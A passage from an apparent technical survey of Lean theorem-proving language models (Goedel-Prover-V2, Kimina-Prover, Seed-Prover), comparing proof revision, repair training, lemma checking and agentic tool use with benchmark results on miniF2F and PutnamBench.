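A model trained only on finished proofs has not been trained to revise failed ones, so the researchers had DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and an early version of their own model produce revisions to train on. In the reinforcement learning that followed, half the prompts asked for a new proof and half for the first revision of a failed one. The researchers used a variant of GRPO, with a reward based on whether Lean accepted the resulting proof. They considered training on whole conversations with Lean, but found this harder to engineer and were unsure it would help.

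Reinforcement learning in V2 used only prompts with a success rate above zero and no higher than 75% for updates. Like expert iteration, it therefore learns nothing from problems the model never solves. The scaffolded problems help only by giving the model related problems that it can solve.

### Averaging models to keep their proofs varied

Training on Lean's verdicts can improve a model's first attempt while making its later attempts less useful. Suppose a model solves one problem in 50% of attempts and another in 5%, and training changes these rates to 90% and 0.5%. The average pass@1 rises from 27.5% to about 45%, but the average pass@32 falls from 90% to 57% because the model now rarely solves the second problem.

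The first Goedel-Prover had shown signs of this. In experiments by Lin and colleagues, GRPO raised its miniF2F score from 57.5% to 60.5% with 32 attempts per problem, but only from 62.7% to 63.1% with 3,200. The model also used `try` more often, which runs a tactic and carries on whether or not it works. The average proof contained 1.5 uses before reinforcement learning and 5.2 afterwards. With direct preference optimization, the method that BFS-Prover used, the average was 10.9.

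V2 addresses this by mixing the trained model with the model it started from. If θ₀ stands for the starting model's parameters and θ for those after training, the researchers use

(1 − α)θ₀ + αθ, with α between 0 and 1.

Averaging follows each main stage of training. As the trained model's share of the mixture grows, pass@1 rises steadily, while pass@32 rises and then falls. The best mixture for repeated sampling therefore has a smaller share of the trained model than the best mixture for a single attempt. Averaging helped more when the model could also revise its proofs.

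### Scores with and without revision

These are V2's scores on the miniF2F test problems. Each attempt is limited to 30,000 tokens without revision, or 40,000 with up to two revisions.

| Model | Attempts | No revision | Up to two revisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 32 | 84.6% | 86.7% |
| 8B | 1,024 | 87.9% | 89.3% |
| 32B | 32 | 88.1% | 90.4% |
| 32B | 128 | 90.5% | 91.9% |
| 32B | 1,024 | 91.8% | 92.6% |
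| 32B | 8,192 | 92.2% | – |

On PutnamBench, the larger model solved 43 problems with 32 attempts and no revision, and 57 when it could revise. With 184 attempts and revision it solved 86, far more than DeepSeek-Prover-V2 solved with 1,024 attempts.

Revision gives the model more chances to find a proof. An attempt with two revisions can contain three complete proofs, so 32 attempts can contain 96. The 32B model scored 90.4% with 32 such attempts. Without revision, it scored 89.8% with 64 proofs and 90.5% with 128, so revision is no better than ordinary sampling when compared by number of proofs. It looks slightly better when compared by tokens. The token limit for 32 attempts with revision equals the limit for about 43 without, which puts revision one or two points ahead.

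Revision had a clearer advantage when Lin and colleagues extended the model's context to 128,000 tokens and allowed five revisions per attempt. With 32 attempts, or at most 192 proofs per problem, the model averaged 92.7%. Independent sampling reached 91.0% with 256 proofs and 92.2% with 8,192. The 92.2% result is only about one problem short of the result with revision, but it took more than 40 times as many proofs.

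The researchers then removed Lean's error messages from the prompt but kept the failed proofs. They report that the score dropped significantly, while removing the model's earlier reasoning lowered it only slightly. The model could make the same number of revisions with or without the messages, so extra samples can't explain the drop. Some of it may come from the change in format, since the model had learned to revise with the messages included.

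### Training on proofs broken on purpose

Large collections of Lean proofs rarely include failed drafts, so there is little natural data on repair. In *Learning to Repair Lean Proofs from Compiler Feedback*, Wang, Chess and colleagues (2026) made their own by altering 39,492 correct proofs and keeping only the versions that Lean rejected, which gave 260,125 examples. The input in each example is a broken proof, Lean's error message and the proof state at the error. The target is the original correct proof and a short explanation of the error, written by DeepSeek-V3.

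They damaged proofs in four ways. In two, a program replaced a cited theorem with a related one, or replaced one to three tactics with similar ones, such as `linarith` for `nlinarith`. In the other two, DeepSeek-V3 incorrectly rewrote a single line, or everything after a certain line.

The researchers trained three models on these examples and gave each one try at repairing each of 1,835 broken proofs of theorems outside the training set. Qwen3-4B, a small general-purpose model, repaired 27.4% of the proofs, up from 1.1% before training. The eight-billion-parameter Goedel-Prover-V2 rose from 15.5% to 34.6%, passing the 26.8% scored by the 32-billion-parameter version without this training. The trained Qwen model scored 0.6 points higher than that 32-billion-parameter version, which is effectively a tie on a test of this size.

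The results for the 8B Goedel-Prover vary greatly with the kind of damage:

| Damage | Test proofs | Repaired before training | Repaired after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar tactic substituted | 398 | 19.6% | 41.7% |
| Related theorem substituted | 1,093 | 12.7% | 36.8% |
| One line rewritten by a model | 200 | 20.0% | 18.5% |
| Rest of proof rewritten by a model | 144 | 19.4% | 20.8% |

Nearly all the gain came from the two kinds of substitution, which a model can learn to reverse by swapping the suspicious name for a similar one. Training hardly changed the results on the rewritten passages, which are closer to the mistakes a language model makes when trying to prove something. Kimina-Prover showed a similar pattern, gaining four points on rewritten lines and less than one on longer passages. The overall improvement therefore probably overstates how much this training would help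 a prover fix its own errors.

The study also can't isolate the effect of the error text, because every model received it. Wang and colleagues did test the written explanations. Training the small model to explain errors as well as repair them lowered its score to 27.4%, from 31.2% with training on repairs alone. But its explanations helped DeepSeek, which repaired 29% of the broken proofs when given them, compared with 4% when given explanations from the untrained Qwen.

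### Learning from a prover's own failures

In *Compile to Compress*, Li, Tian and Wang (2026) trained provers on the provers' own mistakes. They observed that many different failed proofs produce only a few kinds of error message. After they removed variable names and other details, three messages accounted for about half of Kimina-Prover's errors on miniF2F: `linarith` found no proof, a name was unknown, or a block ended with unsolved goals. They argue that if proofs that fail for similar reasons need similar fixes, a model that learns to repair errors on one problem should be better at repairing them on others.

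To create training data, the researchers had a prover make several attempts at each problem and paired a failed proof with a successful one. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from Anthropic, wrote the reasoning that led from the first to the second. The researchers trained the prover on these examples, had it attempt more problems, and trained it again on its successful repairs. They also trained it on an equal number of ordinary proofs so that it could still write proofs from scratch.

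The model's prompt contains the latest failed proof, with each error message inserted at the line where it occurred, but no earlier attempts or reasoning. One test on 477 miniF2F problems compared two independent attempts with one attempt followed by one repair. Two independent attempts solved 277 problems. With a repair, a model trained with messages in place solved 284, while one trained for just as long with all the messages at the end solved only 246. Error text that is hard to connect to the code can therefore make a prover perform worse than plain resampling.

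At test time, a program decides whether to start a new proof or repair an earlier one. The simplest version chooses at random from the original theorem and all the failed proofs so far. With a budget of 64 samples, it starts about five new proofs on average and uses the other 59 samples for repairs. A second version uses a value function to estimate which failed proofs are closest to success.

### Repair and resampling on equal budgets

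Li and colleagues counted each generated proof as one sample, whether it was new or a repair, so their comparison meets the earlier objection directly. They also trained a control model on 43,000 of the prover's own successful proofs. The repair model trained on about 22,400 examples, half of them repairs. These are the results for the 32B Goedel-Prover-V2, where MathOlympiadBench is a set of 360 olympiad-level problems:

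| Method | miniF2F, 64 samples | MathOlympiadBench, 64 samples | PutnamBench, 64 samples | PutnamBench, 256 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, new proofs only | 84.4% | 14.7% | 32 solved | 41 solved |
| Control model, new proofs only | 84.8% | 12.5% | 28 solved | 44 solved |
| Repair model, random choice | 84.4% | 30.3% | 63 solved | 104 solved |
| Repair model, value function | 86.9% | 34.4% | 63 solved | 110 solved |

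Repairing failed proofs more than doubled the number of PutnamBench problems solved, but it made little difference on miniF2F, where most problems were already easy. More training on correct proofs had no comparable effect. Since the test problems weren't in the training data, these results support the claim that skill at repairing proofs carries over from one problem to another.

However, the original model's scores are suspiciously low. Lin and colleagues reported that the same model scored 89.8% on miniF2F with 64 samples and solved 43 PutnamBench problems with only 32. They used Lean 4.9, while Li and colleagues used Lean 4.15, in which some names and tactics had changed. Some of the repairs may have fixed errors caused by the newer version. The control model had trained on proofs that passed in Lean 4.15 and still solved only 44 PutnamBench problems, so training on the new version alone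 doesn't explain the gain. The repair model also did well against V2's own revision mode, which solved 86 problems under Lean 4.9 with 184 attempts of up to three proofs each.

The repair model also generated less text on PutnamBench, averaging 3,555 tokens per sample compared with 10,146 for the original model, and about half as many in total. Its input was almost ten times as long because every repair prompt contains a failed proof and its errors, but processing input usually takes less compute than generating text. On miniF2F, however, the total generated text rose by a fifth.

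### When repair is the better choice

The probability argument that Li and colleagues give for repair is simple. Let d be the chance that a new proof succeeds and r the chance that a repair succeeds, and treat both as constant. If a program spends m of its n samples on new proofs and the rest on repairs, it solves the problem with probability

1 − (1 − d)ᵐ(1 − r)ⁿ⁻ᵐ.

This is higher than 1 − (1 − d)ⁿ, the probability for new proofs alone, exactly when r is greater than d. Suppose d is 1%, r is 2% and the budget is 64. New proofs alone solve the problem 47% of the time, while five new proofs and 59 repairs solve it 71% of the time. If the two rates were swapped, repair would lower the chance of success.

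The results by difficulty fit this account. Here the same repair-trained Goedel-Prover spends 64 samples per miniF2F problem in four different ways. "Easy" means that the original model solved the problem within four samples, "medium" that it needed up to 64, and "hard" that it failed:

| Use of the samples | Easy, 180 problems | Medium, 26 problems | Hard, 38 problems | Total solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
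| New proofs only | 180 | 20 | 4 | 204 |
| Repeated repair | 176 | 16 | 5 | 197 |
| Random choice | 179 | 20 | 7 | 206 |
| Value function | 180 | 22 | 10 | 212 |

Repeated repair did worse overall than never repairing. It can use the whole budget on a proof whose basic idea is wrong, much as best-first search can get stuck below one bad state. The value function's advantage on hard problems comes from only a few problems. The definition of "hard" also favors repair somewhat, because it selects problems on which new proofs had already failed.

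A repair also has to use the failed proof, or it is only another sample. The 8B Goedel-Prover-V2 usually rewrote proofs from scratch when Wang and colleagues gave it Kimina-Prover's failed attempts. But when Li and colleagues inspected repairs in their training data, at least 186 of every 200 built on the earlier proof.

The repair model's success rate also depended heavily on the kind of error. On the hard miniF2F problems, it fixed 4.0% of the errors in which Lean couldn't find a required mathematical structure, such as an ordering on a set of numbers. It fixed 1.4% of unknown names, 0.8% of type mismatches and 0.3% of unsolved goals. It fixed only 0.07% of `linarith` failures, although they were the most common kind of error in the training data. A message about an unknown name identifies the mistake, but a `linarith` failure, like the one on b = 2, doesn't show what to change.

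## Kimina-Prover: long reasoning before a single check

A prover can also avoid errors by thinking longer before it writes the proof. Kimina-Prover, from the nonprofit Project Numina and Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, reasons at length and then writes one complete proof, which Lean checks once and accepts or rejects. *Kimina-Prover Preview* (Wang, Unsal and colleagues, 2025) described the first version in April, and a stronger one followed in July.

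In the earlier 20-step calculation, whole-proof sampling takes little more compute than perfect stepwise checking once nearly every step is right. This supports Kimina-Prover's design, because reasoning can make the steps more reliable. Reasoning also lets the model drop a bad plan within one attempt, which gives it some of the benefit of a tree search without a search program or waiting for Lean. But the model has to check its own work, and it may be wrong about what Lean will accept.

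### Lean fragments inside the reasoning

A correct argument in ordinary language can still be hard to turn into Lean. Kimina-Prover therefore writes pieces of Lean while it is still thinking. Its output has two parts, a long stretch of reasoning and then the final proof. In the first part, informal mathematics alternates with short blocks of tactics, and the final proof should reuse most of those blocks. For the running example, with a + b = 3 and a − b = 1, an output might look like this:

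```text
REASONING
Adding the two equations gives 2a = 4, so a = 2.
    have ha : a = 2 := by linarith
Since a + b = 3, b must be 1.
    have hb : b = 1 := by linarith
After substituting, only 2² − 1² = 3 is left, which is arithmetic.
    rw [ha, hb]
    norm_num

FINAL PROOF
theorem diff_squares (a b : ℝ) (hsum : a + b = 3) (hdiff : a - b = 1) :
    a ^ 2 - b ^ 2 = 3 := by
  have ha : a = 2 := by linarith
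  have hb : b = 1 := by linarith
  rw [ha, hb]
  norm_num
```

Real outputs are much longer and include ideas that the model drops. Lean never runs the blocks in the reasoning, unlike the subgoals in DeepSeek's sketches, which it checked one by one. If the model had written b = 2 in the second block, it would have had to correct the mistake without feedback from Lean.

### Starting data and training

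The training data must contain both parts of the output before reinforcement learning can improve them. According to slides from ICERM (2025), the developers first trained the model on about 20,000 examples of this pattern written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They added informal mathematical reasoning to help the model review its own work better.

Kimina-Prover's reinforcement learning used the method of Kimi k1.5, an earlier Moonshot model. As in DeepSeek's GRPO, each attempt earns 1 if Lean accepts the proof and 0 if it doesn't, and training compares that reward with the average for the same problem. Baksys (2025) confirmed in *Kimina Prover Preview*, a thread on the Lean community's forum, that the developers discarded the text and line number of every error.

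This reward depends only on the final proof, so it doesn't directly reward the model for continuing to write tactic blocks or for making them match the proof. The model could drift away from this format while its score rose, a problem called format collapse in the slides. To prevent this, the developers filtered out attempts that had no tactic blocks or whose blocks didn't sufficiently cover the final code. They also discarded some of the negative examples at random, because a negative update makes everything in a failed output less likely, including its format, even when the only fault was a wrong theorem name.

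The developers later published an open training pipeline, AI-MO's *kimina-prover-rl*, with a stricter rule. An output must pass a set of format checks before it can earn any reward.

### Scores by attempts and by size

The April model has 72 billion parameters and started from Qwen2.5-72B, a general-purpose model from Alibaba. The developers also released smaller versions, which they trained on the large model's outputs. These are the miniF2F test scores for two of the sizes:

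| Attempts per problem | 7B | 72B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.5% | 52.9% |
| 32 | 63.1% | 68.9% |
| 1,024 | 70.8% | 77.9% |
| 8,192 | – | 80.7% |

The large model was the first prover with a published score above 80% on this benchmark. Doubling the number of attempts helps less as the number grows, adding about 3.2 points per doubling between 1 and 32 attempts, 1.8 between 32 and 1,024, and 1.0 after that.

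Wang, Unsal and colleagues claim that performance clearly improves with model size, a trend they say nobody had observed in neural provers before. The table supports this only for repeated attempts. The two models are half a point apart with one attempt, 5.8 points apart with 32, and 7.1 with 1,024. In DeepSeek-Prover-V2, released later the same month, the gap between the two sizes in reasoning mode also grows, from 3.3 points with one attempt to 6.8 with 32. In both cases the small model learned partly from the large one, so the comparisons show more about how much of a large model's skill a small one can absorb than about what each size could learn alone.

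On PutnamBench, one of the open Kimina models solved ten problems with 192 attempts at each. Mert Ünsal, one of the developers, said he first ran 64 attempts and solved nine problems, then ran another 128 and solved ten, and reported the total number of attempts. The result was the best published at the time, but he said the model was still far from solving the hard Putnam problems.

### Testing the efficiency claims

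The developers claim high sample efficiency, meaning good scores from few attempts. Most of the provers they compared against had about seven billion parameters and wrote little or no informal reasoning, so the 72B model used far more computation per attempt. Kimina-Prover's 7B model gives a fairer comparison. With 32 attempts it scored 63.1%, while the first Goedel-Prover, also 7B, scored 57.6% and needed 3,200 attempts to reach 62.7%.

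Long reasoning uses more tokens per attempt, but probably not enough to cancel this advantage. Suppose that a Goedel-Prover proof takes 500 tokens, about the length of a complete proof from DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5. Its 3,200 attempts would then use 1.6 million tokens. Kimina-Prover would use as many in 32 attempts only if they averaged 50,000 tokens each. By comparison, DeepSeek-Prover-V2's small model averaged about 4,500 tokens when it reasoned.

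The claim about tree search also holds up reasonably well at this size. The abstract for a *Kimina-Prover* talk on the website of HKUST, a university in Hong Kong, stresses that the model works without prover feedback, Monte Carlo tree search (the family that includes AlphaProof's search) or value functions. It also has no reward for individual steps. With 1,024 attempts, the 7B model scores 70.8%, the same as BFS-Prover at that size. BFS-Prover had a limit of about 2.5 million tactics per problem, or about 2,400 for each Kimina-Prover attempt. If a tactic averages ten tokens, Kimina-Prover generates less text than that limit allows as long as its attempts average under 24,000 tokens.

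These calculations leave out the training of the 72B model, from which the 7B model learned. The benchmark versions also differ. Junqi Liu, one of the developers, said in Baksys's thread that they had fixed five faulty problems. Even if all five had been impossible to prove before, fixing them would add only about two points, which could affect the tie with BFS-Prover but would not explain the 72B model's lead of almost ten points.

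The results show that a prover could reach the top scores of early 2025 without tree search, a value function or step rewards. As with BFS-Prover, they don't show that the omitted methods would not have helped. They also don't separate the benefit of long reasoning from that of the interleaved format. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 offers some evidence that reasoning helps, because the same model scored 8.6 points higher with reasoning than without it at 32 attempts.

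### Proofs written without seeing the goals

The developers released the miniF2F proofs, and mathematicians who read them were surprised by their length. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had expected about five lines per proof, but he posted one of more than 100 lines in Baksys's thread. That proof solves a 1983 competition problem about logarithms, and the model wrote all of it before Lean checked any part.

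Much of the proof is redundant. It shows that the logarithms of x, y and z are positive, then shows this again inside a later claim. In several places it states a fact, proves the same fact under another name and cites the copy. Michael Stoll, another mathematician, rewrote the argument in about 25 lines.

Some of this style may be an adaptation to working without feedback. Thomas Zhu, who wasn't one of the developers, suggested that the model relies on `have` because the model then states each goal explicitly, and a tactic such as `linarith` can close it completely. A tactic like `simp` may leave a simplified goal, whose exact form the model would have to guess. Zhengying Liu, one of the developers, gave a compatible explanation, saying that the habit arose during training but that the model probably learned the style from human-annotated data.

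Baksys reported little loss of performance on newer versions of Mathlib, which may be another benefit of avoiding tactics with unpredictable results.

### What the developers added in July

Ünsal said in April that the developers were already working on letting the model use Lean while it reasoned, but had found the combination "a bit tricky". Their checking software was not the obstacle, since *Kimina Lean Server*, which they built for large-scale training, can return Lean's messages and the proof states between tactics as well as whether the proof passes.

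The July model made its largest documented gain without either. The model card for *Kimina-Prover-72B*, from Project Numina and Kimi, reports 84.0% on miniF2F with 32 attempts. The model solved 37 more problems than the April model did with the same number of attempts, and eight more than the April model did with 8,192. Both models started from Qwen2.5-72B, so better training raised the score more than taking 256 times as many samples did.

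The first addition was an error-fixing mode, in which the model reads a rejected proof along with Lean's messages and writes a corrected version. In the public demo, a "Try to fix" button appeared when a proof failed. The repair study by Wang, Chess and colleagues, described in the section on Goedel-Prover, independently tested this skill in a smaller Kimina model. According to a summary on Hugging Face, Kimina-Prover-8B fixed 11.1% of deliberately broken proofs in one try each, and 31.9% after further training on repairs. This suggests that the released model had plenty of room to improve at reading errors, although the mistakes in the test were artificial.

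Long reasoning may itself make repair less effective. In *Kimina Prover 72B Release Discussion Thread* (Bailey, 2025), about the July model, a user called GasStationManager argued that the best length of reasoning depends on whether the model can consult Lean afterward. With a budget of 100,000 tokens, a model that writes 20,000 before each check gets five reports from Lean, while one that writes 2,000 gets fifty. The user proposed shorter reasoning or a sketch that Lean checks piece by piece.

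Another user asked the demo to prove that an integral involving √(4 − x²) equals 1. By the ninth page of its output, the model had found a suitable substitution in ordinary language, but it then got stuck in a loop for about 60 pages and never put the substitution into Lean. Bailey replied that language models in general sometimes do this. A shorter limit on the output before each check would have wasted less text, though a check after the ninth page would not by itself have stopped the loop.

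The second addition was a search that trains the model on the problem at hand, as AlphaProof's test-time reinforcement learning does, and collects useful lemmas. *Kimina-Prover* (Wang, Unsal and colleagues, 2025) presented it with the July release. In April, Ünsal had described the underlying question of which related problems a prover should work on to solve the main one. He suggested intermediate lemmas, special cases and relaxed versions of the problem.

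As with DeepSeek-Prover-V2's subgoals, the model can learn from proving a lemma even while all its attempts at the theorem fail. It can also use the lemma in later attempts.

### How far the verdict alone can go

Lemma search and the error-fixing mode address different limits of a single accept-or-reject verdict. Lemma search can still rely on such verdicts, but on smaller statements, while the error-fixing mode uses information that the verdict leaves out. The July score of 84.0% shows that neither is essential for most of miniF2F, whose problems are short enough for a well-trained model to write a fully correct proof within a few dozen attempts.

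A longer proof has more places where a small mistake can ruin a sound argument. Line 74 of the logarithm proof reads `all_goals linarith`, which runs `linarith` on every remaining goal. No goals remained, so the line did nothing and Lean accepted it. Buzzard pointed out that the model could just as easily have written `linarith` alone, which fails when there is nothing left to prove. Lean would then have rejected the whole proof, and a prover that is told only whether the proof passed would have started again from the theorem, even though Lean's error message would have identified the line to delete.

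## Seed-Prover: lemmas as the unit of checking

A prover can divide its work into lemmas and have Lean check each one separately. *Seed-Prover* (2025) describes such a system, introduced in July 2025 by ByteDance, the company behind BFS-Prover. Its model reasons at length before it writes Lean, as Kimina-Prover does, but an error in one lemma doesn't invalidate the others. In the second version, released in December, the model also chooses when to call Lean.

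### Inner claims and separate lemmas

The whole-proof models described so far usually put intermediate claims inside the theorem, as `have` statements. Seed-Prover writes them as lemmas before the theorem. ByteDance's researchers illustrate the difference by proving that 1 + 2 = 3 in both styles. With other names and tactics, their example looks like this:

```lean
-- intermediate claims inside the proof
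theorem inner_version : 1 + 2 = 3 := by
  have claim_a : 1 + 1 = 2 := by norm_num
  have claim_b : 1 + (1 + 1) = 3 := by norm_num
  linarith [claim_a, claim_b]

-- the same claims as separate lemmas
lemma lemma_a : 1 + 1 = 2 := by norm_num

lemma lemma_b : 1 + (1 + 1) = 3 := by norm_num

theorem lemma_version : 1 + 2 = 3 := by
  linarith [lemma_a, lemma_b]
```

The mathematics is the same in both, but `claim_a` and `claim_b` exist only inside the theorem's proof, and each can depend on anything before it. To reuse one elsewhere, a program has to work out which variables and hypotheses the claim needs, as DeepSeek's program did for V2's subgoals. A lemma lists its variables and hypotheses in its own statement, so Lean can check it without the rest of the proof.

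The system can therefore record which lemmas it has proved and concentrate on the others. It can also combine lemmas from different attempts, including failed ones. If one attempt proves lemma A but not lemma B, and another proves B but not A, the system has proofs of both. For each difficult problem, Seed-Prover keeps a pool of lemmas with their statements, proofs, difficulty and dependencies.

A proved lemma is also safer to keep than an accepted tactic such as the earlier `clear hdiff`, which made the goal impossible to prove. A lemma doesn't change the goal, so at worst it is useless. The drawback is that each lemma has to restate the hypotheses it uses. In the example with a + b = 3 and a − b = 1, a lemma about a and b would have to repeat one or both equations if it relied on them.

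*LEAP* (Kung, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested whether sharing lemmas helps a Google system that uses a general-purpose model. The version that shared lemmas across all its proof plans solved 42 of 60 olympiad-style problems, while the version that kept each plan's lemmas separate solved 34.

### Training for refinement

ByteDance trained Seed-Prover with reinforcement learning, using a reward of 1 for an accepted proof and 0 otherwise. A formatting penalty encouraged the model to write lemmas before the theorem. ByteDance left out problems the model already proved in more than a quarter of its attempts, and added easier variants of problems that were too hard.

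Seed-Prover's training prompts also varied. Besides the formal statement, a prompt might contain a hint or proof in ordinary language, lemmas the model had proved or failed to prove, a failed attempt, a summary of earlier attempts, or Lean's error messages. The model learned from these prompts to use the kinds of material it would receive when refining a proof.

### Light, medium and heavy settings

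In the light setting, the model writes a proof and revises it using Lean's messages, for up to 8 to 16 rounds. It also summarizes its earlier work so that it can continue beyond the token limit of a single attempt. The system makes 8 to 16 such attempts per problem, generating between 64 and 256 proofs in one or two hours. ByteDance writes these budgets as n × m, for n attempts with up to m rounds each.

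Seed-Prover reports two kinds of revision. Some fixed errors in Lean syntax, and others changed the plan of the proof, sometimes completely. With refinement, the light setting solved the second problem of the 2022 International Mathematical Olympiad, which took 8,192 attempts without refinement. This is only one problem, but the result is consistent with Goedel-Prover-V2, where repeated revision also matched a much larger number of independent proofs.

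The medium setting adds a second loop for lemmas. The outer loop refines the proof of the theorem as before. When it produces a difficult lemma it can't prove, an inner loop works on that lemma alone, with a budget of 8 × 8. If the inner loop proves at least one lemma, the program adds the result to the outer loop's prompt. A run takes from hours to days, and the finished proof can exceed 1,000 lines.

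Both settings start from the model's attempts at a proof, so they may miss a useful fact that none of those attempts suggests. The heavy setting looks for such facts first. A component called the proposer receives the problem and writes 10 to 50 conjectures at a time, without trying to solve the problem. If the problem asks for all functions that satisfy an equation, the proposer might conjecture that any such function is injective or periodic. Draft, Sketch, and Prove needs an informal proof of the whole problem before it can split the problem into parts, but the proposer needs no such proof.

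The heavy setting works as follows:

1. The proposer fills a pool with about 5,000 conjectures.
2. Seed-Prover tries to prove or disprove each one in the light setting. Those it proves move to the lemma pool.
3. The proposer uses the proved lemmas to suggest more conjectures.
4. After several days, the lemma pool holds thousands of facts. The program ranks them by how seldom the prover managed to prove them, how relevant a language model considers them, and how long their proofs are.
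5. The prover receives a few hundred of the best lemmas and tries the original problem in the medium setting.

The Seed-Prover paper reports that lemmas with a low success rate were often crucial to the final proof. This makes sense because a later attempt gains little from a lemma it could easily prove itself. But the method takes a lot of computation. At 64 proofs per conjecture, testing 5,000 conjectures could take up to 320,000 complete proofs before the final attempt begins.

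### Results of the first version

At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, Seed-Prover worked on problems that experts had translated into Lean by hand. A separate system, Seed-Geometry, handled the geometry problem. ByteDance Seed (2025), the company's research division, reports the following results:

| Problem | Points by the deadline | Time taken | Length of Lean proof |
|---|---|---|---|
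| 1, combinatorics | 2 of 7 | Solved after four more days | 4,000 lines |
| 2, geometry | 7 of 7 | 2 seconds | No Lean proof |
| 3, number theory | 7 of 7 | 3 days | 2,000 lines |
| 4, number theory | 7 of 7 | 3 days | 4,000 lines |
| 5, combinatorics and algebra | 7 of 7 | 1 day | – |
| 6 | 0 of 7 | Not solved | – |

The two systems solved four problems by the deadline, three of them in Lean. The Olympiad's organizers certified their score of 30 points, which was at the silver-medal level. Seed-Prover had found the right construction for Problem 1 by then, but it proved the result only after the deadline. ByteDance includes that later proof in its claim of five solved problems. Seed-Prover solved Problem 5 in its medium setting and needed the heavy setting for Problems 1, 3 and 4.

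Seed-Geometry also provides some evidence on how well stepwise search works. It adds points and lines to a diagram one at a time, and after each addition a program derives every fact it can. ByteDance trained a value function for this search but left it out of the final system because the function's errors could make a long search worse. Proposing all the additions at once gave much worse results than proposing them one by one. Seed-Geometry is a specialized geometry program, so these findings may not apply to Lean.

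On miniF2F, Seed-Prover solved all but one of the 244 test problems. On PutnamBench, it solved 201 of 657 problems in the light setting, and running the medium setting on the rest raised the total to 331. It also solved 121 of 155 problems from past Olympiads, including 72 of 85 in algebra but only 7 of 14 in combinatorics. On CombiBench, a benchmark of combinatorics problems, it solved 30 of 100.

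### The case for checking lemmas

*Seed-Prover 1.5* argues that stepwise provers call Lean too often and whole-proof provers call it too seldom. The earlier calculation for a 20-step proof can show what lies between the two. Suppose the proof divides into four lemmas of five steps each, and the model rewrites a lemma from the beginning whenever Lean rejects it. As before, each step has the same chance of being right, independently of the others, and Lean catches every mistake. The average amount of work per finished proof is then:

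| What Lean checks | Steps written, if 80% are right | Calls to Lean | Steps written, if 95% are right | Calls to Lean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 25 | 25 | 21 | 21 |
| A five-step lemma | 61 | 12 | 26 | 5 |
| The whole proof | 1,735 | 87 | 56 | 3 |

When 80% of steps are right, checking lemmas needs about half as many calls as checking steps, and far less writing than checking whole proofs. For a better model, checking whole proofs needs the fewest calls but still takes about twice as much writing as checking lemmas. The calculation assumes that the model has already found four true lemmas that prove the theorem, which may be the hardest part. The result supports ByteDance's argument in principle, but the researchers did not train otherwise identical models to check their work at different intervals.

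### An agent that chooses when to call Lean

The main model in Seed-Prover 1.5 is an agent, meaning that it can call other programs as it works and read their output before it continues. It reasons in ordinary language and has three tools:

- Lean, which normally receives one lemma at a time. If Lean accepts the lemma, the program saves it, and later lemmas can use it.
- A search of Mathlib, which returns the theorems and definitions closest in meaning to a query.
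- Python, for numerical experiments and other calculations.

The model can call these tools in any order. A run ends when Lean accepts the theorem or when the model reaches its limit of 28 tool calls or 64,000 tokens. If it reaches the limit, the model can summarize the run and start a new one from the summary. A budget of 8 × 8 here means eight attempts of up to eight runs each, for a maximum of 1,792 tool calls.

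Saving lemmas leaves more room for reasoning. If a proof has ten lemmas of 500 tokens each, an agent that rewrites the complete proof for every check writes 5,000 tokens per check, so 12 checks would nearly fill the 64,000-token limit. Submitting one lemma takes 500 tokens. However, checking the complete proof can reveal errors in several lemmas at once, so this approach may need fewer checks.

Library search may also reduce the number of calls to Lean. *Understanding Tool-Augmented Agents for Lean Formalization* (2026) tested agents that translate mathematics into Lean. Adding search to an agent that already received Lean's feedback reduced its calls to Lean by 27% to 30%. The paper suggests this is because an agent without search has to find missing names by trial and error from Lean's messages.

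Training for the second version started from the first version's model. The researchers taught it to use the tools on synthetic examples and then trained it with reinforcement learning. The model received +1 if Lean accepted the final proof and −1 if not, with no separate reward for proving a lemma or making a well-timed tool call. An attempt that ran out of calls or tokens also received −1, which gave the model a reason to avoid wasted calls.

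To choose the training problems, the researchers ran the starting model up to 32 times on each candidate. They dropped problems it proved more than three times and problems it couldn't prove with any kind of prompt. They kept some that it could prove only with a summary of earlier failures. Training the model to prove these from the statement alone let it learn from problems that ordinary sampling had not solved.

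The training method, VAPO, changes the model gradually, as GRPO does. For a token t in attempt i, it minimizes

−min( rᵢₜAᵢₜ, clip(rᵢₜ, 1 − ε₁, 1 + ε₂)Aᵢₜ ),

where rᵢₜ is the token's probability under the model in training divided by its probability under the model that wrote the attempt. Aᵢₜ is the token's advantage, and the clipping limits the size of each change. Unlike GRPO, which gives every token in a proof the same advantage, VAPO uses a value function to estimate a separate one for each token, so the training can in principle give a useful tool call more credit than a wasted one in the same attempt.

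### Did the agent learn when to ask?

Over more than 1,000 training steps, the agent's success rate on the training problems rose from about 50% to nearly 90%. The average number of tool calls fell from about 15 to 10, and the average length of an attempt fell from about 28,000 tokens to 17,000. The researchers take this as a sign that the model learned to use its tools more strategically, with less trial and error.

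However, the higher success rate could explain both declines by itself. A successful attempt stops as soon as Lean accepts the theorem, while a failed one often continues until it reaches a limit. As an invented example, if successful attempts always took 9 calls and 14,000 tokens, and failed ones took 21 calls and 42,000 tokens, the averages would be 15 calls and 28,000 tokens at a 50% success rate. At 90%, they would fall to about 10 calls and 17,000 tokens, even though neither kind of attempt had become shorter. The averages alone are therefore not enough to determine whether the model learned when to call its tools.

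Better evidence comes from how often the agent searched Mathlib. Later versions of the model solved more benchmark problems and used fewer searches on the ones they solved. Since this comparison leaves out failures, a change in the failure rate can't explain the drop. The researchers think the model learned facts during training that it had previously looked up. The agent also searched about ten times per attempt on FATE-H but only once or twice on PutnamBench, which suggests that it searches more when a problem depends on the library. FATE-H problems may also take longer in general.

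Fewer calls aren't always an improvement. *When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) describes a small general-purpose model trained with ReTool, which is similar to ByteDance's method for tool use. The model became more accurate on its training problems while using its tools less and less, but a method that preserved tool use did better on new problems. Seed-Prover 1.5 can't stop using Lean altogether, because its proof has to pass, but it could still learn to search or test its lemmas too rarely.

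Training doesn't always reduce tool use. *Efficient Agentic Reinforcement Learning with On-Policy Intrinsic Knowledge Boundary Enhancement* (2026) reports that tool calls increased steadily as a question-answering agent trained with GRPO.

Seed-Prover 1.5 failed most of its attempts of 32,000 to 64,000 tokens throughout training. Each attempt earned a reward of +1 if it succeeded and −1 if it failed, and the average for these long attempts rose but stayed negative.

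### The sketch model

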